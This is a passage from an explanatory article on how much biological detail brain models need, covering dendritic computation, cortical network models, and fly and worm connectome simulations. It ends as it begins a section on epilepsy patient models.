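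A somewhat more detailed point neuron model can transfer better to new conditions. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* compares two adaptive models on pyramidal cells, one of which has a threshold that also responds to the voltage before a spike. After fitting to input like that of the test, the model with this feature scored 0.83 and the other scored 0.76. After fitting to a different set of recordings, made to measure how the firing rate depends on the current, they scored 0.75 and 0.49, a gap almost four times as large.

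### When the input arrives through the dendrites

In most of these tests, the experimenter injected current directly into the cell body. In a brain, the dendrites first combine thousands of inputs, so a test that bypasses them can't show how much detail a model of the dendrites needs.

One part of the 2009 competition used a second electrode, placed 600 to 700 micrometres up the main dendrite of a large pyramidal cell. The best entry was again a threshold model, with two added equations for the dendrite, and it scored 83.8%. Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, later used a model with two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the dendrite, that could predict spikes when both received input at once. They found that the model worked well only if the dendrite could generate its own electrical events. These tests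 delivered input through two electrodes, whereas a pyramidal cell in the brain receives it through thousands of synapses.

Nobody can yet control and record every synapse on a living pyramidal cell, so researchers have studied this question with detailed simulations. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London took a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex, sent random input to more than a thousand synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units, to predict the spikes from the input to within a millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough.

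Magnesium blocks NMDA receptors until the local voltage rises. If ten inputs arrive close together on one branch, each raises the local voltage, which helps unblock the others' receptors, and the branch can produce a large, long-lasting response. The same ten inputs scattered over the cell may do little. The effect of an input therefore depends on which of its neighbours are active and when, and a weighted sum of inputs cannot represent that.

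The number of layers needed also depends on the kind of network used. Beniaguev's networks had no memory, so they had to examine a long stretch of past input at every step. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues built a model with internal variables that decay at different speeds, much as a neuron's do, and grouped the inputs into branches. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, whereas the layered networks had needed millions, so much of the apparent complexity came from using unsuitable building blocks.

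A model needs less detail to make easier predictions. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel showed that a two-layer network could predict the average firing rate of a detailed model of a hippocampal cell. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage in the cell body of a simulated pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the cortex, under input like that in a living brain. A weighted sum of the inputs followed by one curved function was more than 90% accurate. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding of five to eight layers, because the cells and the targets were different. A spike depends on whether the voltage crosses a threshold at a particular moment, so small errors in voltage can become missing or misplaced spikes.

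All of these networks imitated simulated cells, so any error in the simulation, such as too many NMDA receptors, carries over to the conclusion. The studies show that dendrites with realistic properties could perform elaborate computations, but not how often a cortical cell in a behaving animal does so.

### Why a coarse description can look simple

A recording from the cell body could give the impression that dendrites do very little. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, demonstrates the problem with an invented neuron small enough to calculate exactly. It has two dendritic branches with three inputs each, and every input is on or off with equal probability. The chance of a spike is

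P = 0.06 + 0.40(x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub>x<sub>5</sub>x<sub>6</sub>).

A branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are on, which crudely approximates what NMDA receptors do. The chance of a spike is 6% if no branch has all its inputs on, 46% if one does and 86% if two do.

Suppose an observer can't see the six inputs and measures only each branch's total, which saturates at 2. Two active inputs and three active inputs both give a total of 2, although only three active inputs have any effect. Of the four input patterns with this total, three contain two active inputs and one contains three. If the other branch's total is below 2, the observer's best prediction is a 16% chance of a spike for all four patterns, when the true chance is 6% with two active inputs and 46% with three. An observer at the cell body measures only the average of the two branches,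 so it also can't tell which branch a signal came from.

At each stage Dehghani fits an additive model, in which each measured variable shifts the log-odds of a spike by an amount that doesn't depend on the other variables. We can compare its predictions with the best possible predictions from the same measurements.

| What the observer measures | Information available about the spike | Share captured by the additive model | Information captured by the additive model |
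|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 bits | 55% | 0.086 bits |
| Two branch totals | 0.029 bits | 96% | 0.027 bits |
| One value at the cell body | 0.024 bits | 100% | 0.024 bits |

The available information falls by 85%, and coarse-graining cannot increase it. The additive model's share rises because the coarser measurements leave out exactly the distinctions it couldn't handle. When only one variable is left, it has nothing to interact with, so the model's share must be 100%. But the neuron is the same in all three rows and still responds only to complete triplets.

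Dehghani uses the term "denominator trap" for the mistake of taking a high share as a sign of a simple mechanism. Reporting how much information remains, as well as the share captured, avoids this mistake. Here the additive model accounts for 13.6% of the total uncertainty about the spike with all six inputs, and 3.7% with only the value at the cell body.

How simple a neuron looks also depends on how it combines its branches. If the cell body weights the branches 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equally, each pair of branch totals gives a different value, so the branches can still be told apart. The share captured by a straight-line version of the additive model then drops from 98.9% to 78.4%.

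The example is relevant to recordings of real populations. Dehghani discusses a recent analysis in which direct dependence on a few other recorded neurons accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity in mice, and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. These are shares of the total uncertainty, so a model that accounts for 90% is clearly a good predictor. We still can't tell from it how the cell produces its output, because different arrangements of inputs and branches can produce the same relation between recorded cells.

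### One visual cortex, built twice

Errors in individual cells may average out in a network, or they may accumulate. To find out, Billeh, Cai and colleagues built two versions of a patch of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes (*Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*, 2020). One used compartment models and the other used point neurons. Every neuron in one network has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and targets (Allen Institute for Brain Science, *About the model*). Any difference between the two must therefore come from the neuron models or from the strengths of the synapses, which the team had to tune.

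The patch is a cylinder of cortex 845 micrometres in radius, with 230,924 neurons in 17 classes. In the detailed version, the 51,978 neurons in the central core are compartment models. The other 178,946 are integrate-and-fire neurons in a surrounding ring, which keeps the core from behaving like tissue with a cut edge. The team presented moving patterns and other images to both networks, and compared the neurons' firing rates and preference for particular directions of movement with recordings from awake mice. The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates.

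This supports using point neurons to predict firing rates, with some reservations. The team tuned both networks to match recorded activity, and changes to the synapses during tuning can hide a difference between the neuron models. Comparing distributions of firing rates is also a weak test of individual cells. If two neurons fire at 2 and 10 spikes a second in one version and at 10 and 2 in the other, the distributions are identical but neither cell's rate matches. Each neuron has a counterpart in the other network, so a stricter, cell-by-cell comparison is possible.

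A third reservation is that the compartment neurons had Hodgkin-Huxley channels in the cell body but passive dendrites, which conduct current without active channels to amplify it. The comparison therefore tested what a cell's shape adds to its firing, but not what active dendrites add. It doesn't show whether the layers that Beniaguev and colleagues found in a single cell would matter to a network.

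The detailed version takes far more computation to run. If each core neuron had 100 compartments, the computer would have to update 5.2 million voltages at every time step, as well as the channels, instead of 52,000 voltages for the same cells as point neurons. Using point neurons therefore allows experiments that would otherwise be impractical. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* describes a network of 51,978 point neurons, based on the Billeh model, whose synapses the researchers trained until it performed several visual tasks. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* presents a newer network of about 67,000 spiking neurons, with synapses based on electron microscopy and recordings of connected cells. It uses deep learning to bring the network's activity close to large-scale recordings.

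Some predictions do need the cell's shape. An electrode outside the cells picks up the voltage that their currents create in the surrounding fluid. If a current I<sub>k</sub> flows out of the membrane at a distance r<sub>k</sub> from the electrode, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue, the voltage at the electrode is

φ = Σ<sub>k</sub> I<sub>k</sub> / (4πσr<sub>k</sub>).

The currents entering and leaving a cell add up to zero. In a point neuron, they are all the same distance from the electrode, so the extracellular potential is exactly zero. In a real pyramidal cell, current might enter a dendrite and leave near the cell body, at distances of 50 and 500 micrometres from the electrode. With a typical conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, 1 nanoampere entering the dendrite contributes about −5.3 microvolts at the electrode, and the same current leaving near the cell body contributes about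 +0.5, for a net signal of about −5 microvolts. Many cells receiving input at the same depth together produce a signal that experimenters can easily record.

Rimehaug and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, used the detailed visual cortex model to explain such signals, recorded from 58 mice. Adjusting the strengths of the synapses could change the firing rates with little effect on the pattern of currents. Moving synapses to other places on the dendrites changed the currents but hardly affected the firing rates. Spikes alone therefore leave the positions of the synapses largely undetermined, and measuring the currents helps to determine them.

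A network simulation doesn't have to include the shapes of its neurons, even when the goal is to calculate the extracellular signal. In 2016 Espen Hagen and colleagues simulated a network of point neurons, stored its spikes, and then used them as input to separate model cells with realistic dendrites to calculate the signal. This works as long as the point neurons produce accurate spikes and the extracellular signal doesn't affect the spikes.

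### What the Blue Brain reconstruction gained from its detail

The best-known attempt to include as much detail as possible is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram led in Switzerland. In 2015 his team published a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The reconstruction had about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, with realistic shapes, and about 37 million synapses. Nobody had measured most of the connections, so the team placed the reconstructed cells in the volume and inferred the synapses from where their branches overlapped, within limits set by measured densities.

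The simulated tissue reproduced the results of a range of experiments it had not been tuned to match, which is a harder test than matching the data used to build a model. It could also switch abruptly between two states, depending on the level of calcium in the surrounding fluid. At high levels, as in many slice experiments, large groups of neurons fired together. At lower levels, closer to those in a living brain, the neurons fired much more independently. Calcium affects how reliably synapses release their transmitter, so the finding connects a chemical measurement to the activity of the whole tissue.

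It's less clear that this needed the cells' shapes. In 2016 Christian Rössert and colleagues, working on the same project, automatically converted the reconstruction into point neurons. They moved every synapse to the cell body, filtered its current to imitate the effect of the dendrite, and fitted an adaptive integrate-and-fire model to each cell. The simplified network was slightly further from the transition to joint firing, but otherwise agreed well with the detailed one in most tests. However, the filters and fits applied near one chosen state of activity, and they came from the detailed model, so the detail was still useful for building the simpler one.

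Earlier work had produced some of the same results with less detailed neurons. In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann simulated about 80,000 identical integrate-and-fire neurons, using connection probabilities from published experiments. They obtained realistic differences in firing rate between the layers of the cortex and between excitatory and inhibitory cells. Wiring alone seems to account for much of the cortex's spontaneous activity.

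Critics of the Blue Brain approach mostly objected to its aims. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project, the much larger European programme that grew out of it, as too narrow in its approach and badly governed. That year Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued that large brain models would be useful only if researchers tied them closely to behaviour and could vary the level of detail. The 2015 reconstruction performed no task, so researchers couldn't use it to find out which of its details matter for perception or action, though Rössert's conversion did give them a way to vary the detail. The reconstruction was most informative about how synapses are distributed in the tissue and what happens when its chemistry changes.

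### Do the details shape the brain's algorithms?

Understanding what a circuit computes may need even less biological detail than matching a neuron's spikes. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish details that constrain which algorithms a brain can use from details that merely support whatever algorithm it runs. In a computer, the chemistry of the silicon supports any program, while limited memory rules some programs out. Whittington and Dorrell argue that only a few biological details constrain the brain's algorithms. Their two main examples are that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes and synapses use energy.

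These two facts can determine what single neurons do. Suppose two neurons have to encode two unrelated quantities, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron encodes one quantity, the average sum of their squared activities, a simple measure of energy, is 2/3. The pair could instead encode the sum and the difference of the quantities, each divided by √2 to keep the overall spread the same. But the difference is sometimes negative and a firing rate can't be, so the second neuron needs a raised baseline. This increases the energy to 7/6, which is 75% more for the same information. A network that saves energy will therefore give each neuron its own quantity, which may be why the brain has cells that respond to one recognisable thing, such as an animal's position. If firing rates could be negative, or if energy use didn't matter, the two codes would be equally good.

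As evidence, Whittington and Dorrell cite artificial networks of simple units that, when trained on a task under such constraints, often develop responses like those of real neurons. For example, networks trained to track their own position have developed the same kind of circuit that represents direction in flies. Whittington and Dorrell suggest, with some reluctance, that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) play a smaller part in most of the cases known so far. They also list exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes, and say that their thesis is far from proven. Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Researchers have a fair idea of what the circuits there compute, but often lack one for the circuits involved in vision.

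The deep networks of Beniaguev and colleagues don't refute this, because a few extra point neurons could replace one elaborate dendrite, and the algorithm might be the same. But dendrites could still affect which algorithm uses the least energy. If a single cell can detect a combination of inputs that would otherwise take a small network, the energy limits that Whittington and Dorrell emphasise would favour algorithms that use many such combinations. One could test this by training two networks on the same task with the same energy limit, one with NMDA-like branches and one without, and comparing what their neurons respond to.

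## Is a wiring diagram enough to predict what a brain does?

Whittington and Dorrell suspect that ion channels and dendrites matter little to the brain's algorithms. If so, a network of simple neurons with the right connections should reproduce much of what a brain does. Researchers can test this in the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans* because they have each animal's connectome, a map of all the neurons in its nervous system and the synapses between them.

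### What the map contains

To make a connectome, researchers cut a nervous system into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They count the synapses between each pair of neurons. In the fly, software also predicts from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, which usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits its targets.

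The number of synapses is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes five. If each of B's synapses passes three times as much current as each of A's, B has the stronger influence, 15 units to 10. The current depends on how much transmitter A and B release and on the receptors in C, and the fly map shows neither. It also leaves out each cell's excitability, how fast its voltage leaks away, the neuromodulators around it, and gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to another.

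A wiring diagram can leave unclear even whether a connection excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues describe a worm neuron, AFD, that has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate but instead excites it by releasing a peptide.

Adding molecules to the map would fill only some of these gaps. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) warns that the number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as its strength, and that a snapshot of dead tissue may not show how recent activity had changed the cells.

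### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as identical integrate-and-fire cells. Each cell rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and is silent until something excites it. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the same constant for every connection, and is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

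The team adjusted only this constant. They chose it so that making the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

A spike raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts per synapse, much less than 0.275 millivolts, because the synaptic drive fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds while the voltage follows it with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A silent neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which takes simultaneous spikes through about 162 synapses. If each input neuron makes 20 synapses onto it, nine input neurons have to fire together.

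To test the model, the team used flies in which light could activate a chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They tried 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no lift" would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions they could test, Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 91%, or 84% without this experiment, and the lower figure is the fairer summary.

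The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. In experiments, as predicted, activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but did not stop them from responding to sugar 20 times as concentrated. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response even to the concentrated sugar.

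How one neuron affects another depends on the rest of the network as well as the direct connections between them. For example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on these counts alone, both should activate it. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons cancelled the other group's effect in the simulation, though nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

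Some of the model's errors come from information that the map lacks. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom releases the feeding circuit by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Since every neuron in the model starts out silent, inhibiting one changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, probably acts through neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that the model leaves out.

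Changing the constant by 30% in either direction, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, left the accuracy at 85% or more. Changing the sign of a whole class of neurons made the predictions worse. When glutamate was treated as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### Training the missing numbers

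In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They filled in the missing values by requiring the model to detect motion too. All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the wiring.

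The team trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, repeatedly adjusting the 734 numbers to reduce its error. A small extra network converted the simulated fly neurons' activity into the estimate. It received the activity at only one moment at a time, so the simulated neurons had to detect the movement.

The team trained 50 models without using any recordings from flies, then compared the best ten with results from 26 published studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion.

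Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers accurately predicted whether cells prefer brightening or darkening, but they predicted direction preferences badly. Training on the task didn't help much if a model had only the connections between cell types, without those between individual neurons. Predicting direction required both the detailed wiring and the task.

The 50 models differed in how their T4c cells, a type of cell that responds to upward motion in a real fly, responded to motion. These cells preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group with the correct direction did best, but its error was only 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite direction. In a circuit that nobody has recorded,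 a gap that small would be a poor reason to trust one group over another.

Recording a single type of cell could help show which models of a circuit are right. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, those models also had the right preferences in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

They also tested when this method works, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain, gave a second network the same connections, and trained the second on the same task. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80%, the median correlation was only 0.38, because a dense network can solve the task in many more ways. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so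 measurements of strength would be especially valuable.

### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

Two networks with identical wiring can behave quite differently. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other and both receive a steady input of 1. Each neuron's firing rate is its input minus the other neuron's rate, multiplied by its excitability, and can't fall below zero. If both neurons have an excitability of 0.5, they settle at a rate of 1/3, since 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. If both have an excitability of 2, with the same wiring, any small difference between their rates grows until the faster neuron fires at a rate of 2 and the other is silent.

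We could tell which circuit we have by recording one neuron. If the two neurons have equal excitability and the recorded one settles at 1/3, their excitability must be 0.5 and the other neuron must also be at 1/3.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how far this reasoning extends to large networks. Each simulation paired a "teacher" network, representing the brain, with a "student" that had the same wiring but unknown properties for each neuron. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it also matched the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult circuit that represents the fly's heading.

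In a talk on the same theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that a connectome often doesn't determine a network's activity, even when the network has to perform a specific task. But when a student network with the same wiring was also given recordings from a small number of neurons, it predicted the others far better than chance. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. A student without the wiring could not predict the unrecorded neurons.

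The theory also helps identify which neurons to record first. Its main limitation is that the teacher and student follow the same kind of equations, whereas a real brain has components, such as neuropeptides, that the student lacks.

### Signals that don't use the wiring

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its connectome is the oldest and most thoroughly studied. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023) tested how well the connectome predicts how activity spreads. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, activated the neurons one at a time, and measured calcium changes in the rest of the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

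They compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but overall its predictions were worse than guessing the same average response for every pair. Many neurons with a direct synapse between them had no detectable effect on each other. The fit improved when the team let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing connection, but it was still poor, so unknown strengths can't be the whole explanation.

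Neuropeptides account for part of the gap. Neurons can release these molecules away from synapses, and the molecules then drift to other cells. The team repeated the experiment on mutant worms that can't release them normally. The mutants had fewer working connections, and their responses were closer to what the wiring predicted. For example, a neuron called RID strongly affects three types of neuron that it has no direct synapse with, but in the mutants those neurons responded to it weakly or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way.

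Researchers can also map neuropeptide signals between neurons, though not from microscope images of synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons have receptors for it and where the neurons are. The resulting draft network is dense.

Wiring may predict activity better in a healthy worm than it did in these experiments. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications make them sluggish even when they are free to move. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Peptides may matter less for fast signals in larger brains, where they have further to drift.

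The fly model did much better than the worm simulation partly because it faced an easier test. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a strong pathway from the senses to a muscle would switch on, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they measured. A wiring diagram may therefore be enough for many yes-or-no predictions about strong pathways, but not for predicting how strongly each cell will respond.

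### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The tests so far concerned particular neurons. A model can also control a simulated body, but judging it by how lifelike the animal looks can be misleading. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's legs.

The brain was a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses. The body was a physical model of a fly with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its joints and body. The team connected the sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. They did not train these connections or the simulated brain.

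The only trained part was the link between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, an artificial neural network that converted the motor neurons' activity into forces at the joints. It was trained with deep reinforcement learning, which tries many slightly different movements and reinforces those that score well. The score measured how closely the simulated legs followed the joint movements of real walking flies.

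The simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs. But worms have no legs and move by wriggling. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model.

A simple calculation shows how the trained link could do this. Suppose signals from the moving legs make the activity of one worm neuron rise and fall as cos *t*, and that of another as cos(*t* − 60°). A leg joint needs to follow sin *t*, which neither neuron produces. But sin *t* equals the second signal minus half the first, all divided by 0.866. Two adjustable weights are enough to turn almost any pair of out-of-step rhythms into the one the leg needs. The worm's wiring only has to supply some variety of signals, and training sets the weights that combine them.

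Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would work equally well, but they did not test this. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife asked them to test it by replacing the connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections, or using a simpler source of rhythms. Without these comparisons, we don't know whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

Two of the three reviews suggested that the trained link might have used a real feature of the worm's brain. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so their circuits can produce rhythms, and simple rhythm-generating circuits are thought to drive walking in flies as well. One review added that the method may work mainly for rhythmic behaviour, and that making a worm's brain steer a fly by sight would probably be harder.

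Reviewers also asked how anyone could have recognised a meaningless model if the team hadn't built it to be meaningless. If the team had used a fly's brain with the wrong values for its neurons, the walking might have looked just as good, because the trained part would have hidden the error.

Walking is weak evidence that the model's brain is right, because the model would probably have walked even with a wrong one. Suppose training succeeds 99% of the time with the correct brain and 95% of the time with a wrong one. Seeing the fly walk then raises the odds that the brain is correct by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. By contrast, when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their fly brain model, the sugar neurons activated the feeding motor neuron in 1 of 100 simulations, whereas with the real wiring they did so in 100%. That result favours the real wiring over a shuffled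 one by a factor of about 100.

Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies. Lifelike movement therefore doesn't require a model of the brain.

### The embodied fly from Eon Systems

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company called it a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. A launch text that Human Progress reposted attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also says the brain model, from Shiu and colleagues, predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the model's score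 in the light experiment, where always predicting "no lift" would have scored 87%.

Eon Systems' technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. It describes the fly as a combination of existing parts. The brain is the integrate-and-fire model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The visual system comes from Lappalainen and colleagues, and the body is the published model NeuroMechFly.

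Every 15 milliseconds, the simulation passes information between the brain and the body. Sugar on the virtual fly's legs or proboscis activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. The types DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction of turning, and oDN1 sets the forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.

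Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs, and their makers had already trained them to imitate walking flies. The company compares its method to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the lifelike walking is evidence about the controllers, not the brain.

Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each sensation activates the model brain and how much a given firing rate turns the simulated fly or speeds it up. The company calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The brain model could activate neurons involved in escape, but the body had no escape behaviour yet. The model has no hunger, hormones or learning, and it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements.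 It also uses signals from only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

The Eon fly is still a better model than the digital sphinx. Its sensory signals enter through the correct neurons, and the neurons that control turning and grooming do the same in real flies. Experiments on flies had also supported the feeding and grooming circuits before the model had a body. But the video adds little to that evidence, and the company's post includes no results for a fly with shuffled brain wiring.

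### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) later ran this comparison in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulating 172,433 neurons from a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that in this connectome, neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. This suggests that a model without the nerve cord misses much of how a fly controls its movements.

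Minnick and colleagues kept the parameters from Shiu's model and did not train the network. Two fixed rules connected it to the NeuroMechFly body. One converted odours and approaching objects into sensory activity, and the other converted the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps and turns. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas with 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. In the rewired network, every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners.

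| Simulated fly | Average number of odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body (the odour-learning centre) disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

Flies that replayed the leg commands of successful flies with their senses switched off reached only 2% of the sources. The fly's success therefore depended on its wiring and sensory feedback, not on a stored pattern of steps.

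However, the network had errors that were not apparent from its success. A smell activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To fix this, the team had to weaken one class of synapses to 15% of their original strength. Activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side, which turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The signal for an emergency take-off didn't reach its motor neuron until the team added a connection to represent a gap junction.

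*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the number and strength of each neuron's connections in the larva's brain determine the overall size of a response, while the exact wiring determines where an input's effects go. A shuffled network that preserves those numbers and strengths can therefore be good enough for predicting the size of a response but bad for predicting where an input's effects go.

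The comparison can also unfairly favour the real wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers often adjust the unmeasured values until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the shuffled versions. Shiu and colleagues' comparison has this problem, because they chose their one constant to make the sugar neurons drive MN9 through the real wiring. Minnick and colleagues' test is less affected, because they took that constant from a model of a different fly, where it had been adjusted for feeding, not navigation. But a rewired network might still have reached more odour sources with its own best constant.

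Liu measured the effect in a model of the mushroom body that learns to tell rewarded smells from punished ones. Liu scored the model by how accurately it remembered 60 smells at the end of training. One of the shuffled versions mixed up the outputs of different types of Kenyon cell.

| How Liu set the unmeasured values | Advantage of the real wiring |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for the real wiring and reused for the shuffled one | +0.09 |
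| Adjusted separately for each wiring | +0.09 |
| Adjusted separately, using only values consistent with measurements | −0.09 |

The reversal came almost entirely from one value, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ type. The model with the real wiring worked best when this share was low, and it failed to learn at all at 44%, which is about the share that imaging suggests in real flies. Real flies learn with this wiring, so the fault must be in the rest of the model, and we can learn little about the fly by comparing real and shuffled wiring under those conditions.

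Other conclusions held whatever values Liu chose. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the circuit that tracks the fly's heading produced a stable signal only with the real pattern of connections.

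## Which levels help to predict what will happen to a patient?

Nobody has mapped every synapse in a human brain, so a model of a particular patient usually represents whole regions and the bundles of fibres between them. One of the most developed models of this kind helps doctors plan epilepsy surgery. Epilepsy affects about 50 million people, and drugs fail to control seizures in roughly a third of them. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* reports that around 40% of drug-resistant patients still have seizures after surgery, a figure that has barely improved in 50 years.

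The neuroscientist Viktor Jirsa leads the Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) project in Marseille. He explains in MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Neuroscience* that when epilepsy surgery fails, it is usually because doctors haven't found all the regions that start seizures. Doctors look for these regions by implanting electrodes, but they can't put them everywhere, so Jirsa's team uses a model to estimate what the electrodes miss.

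### Replacing a population with its average

A neural mass model can have as few as one averaged variable, such as A, the share of a population's neurons that are active. Each neuron fires if its input exceeds its threshold, and thresholds differ from cell to cell, so a stronger average input activates a larger share of the cells along an S-shaped curve. Some of that input comes from the population itself and grows with A. This gives

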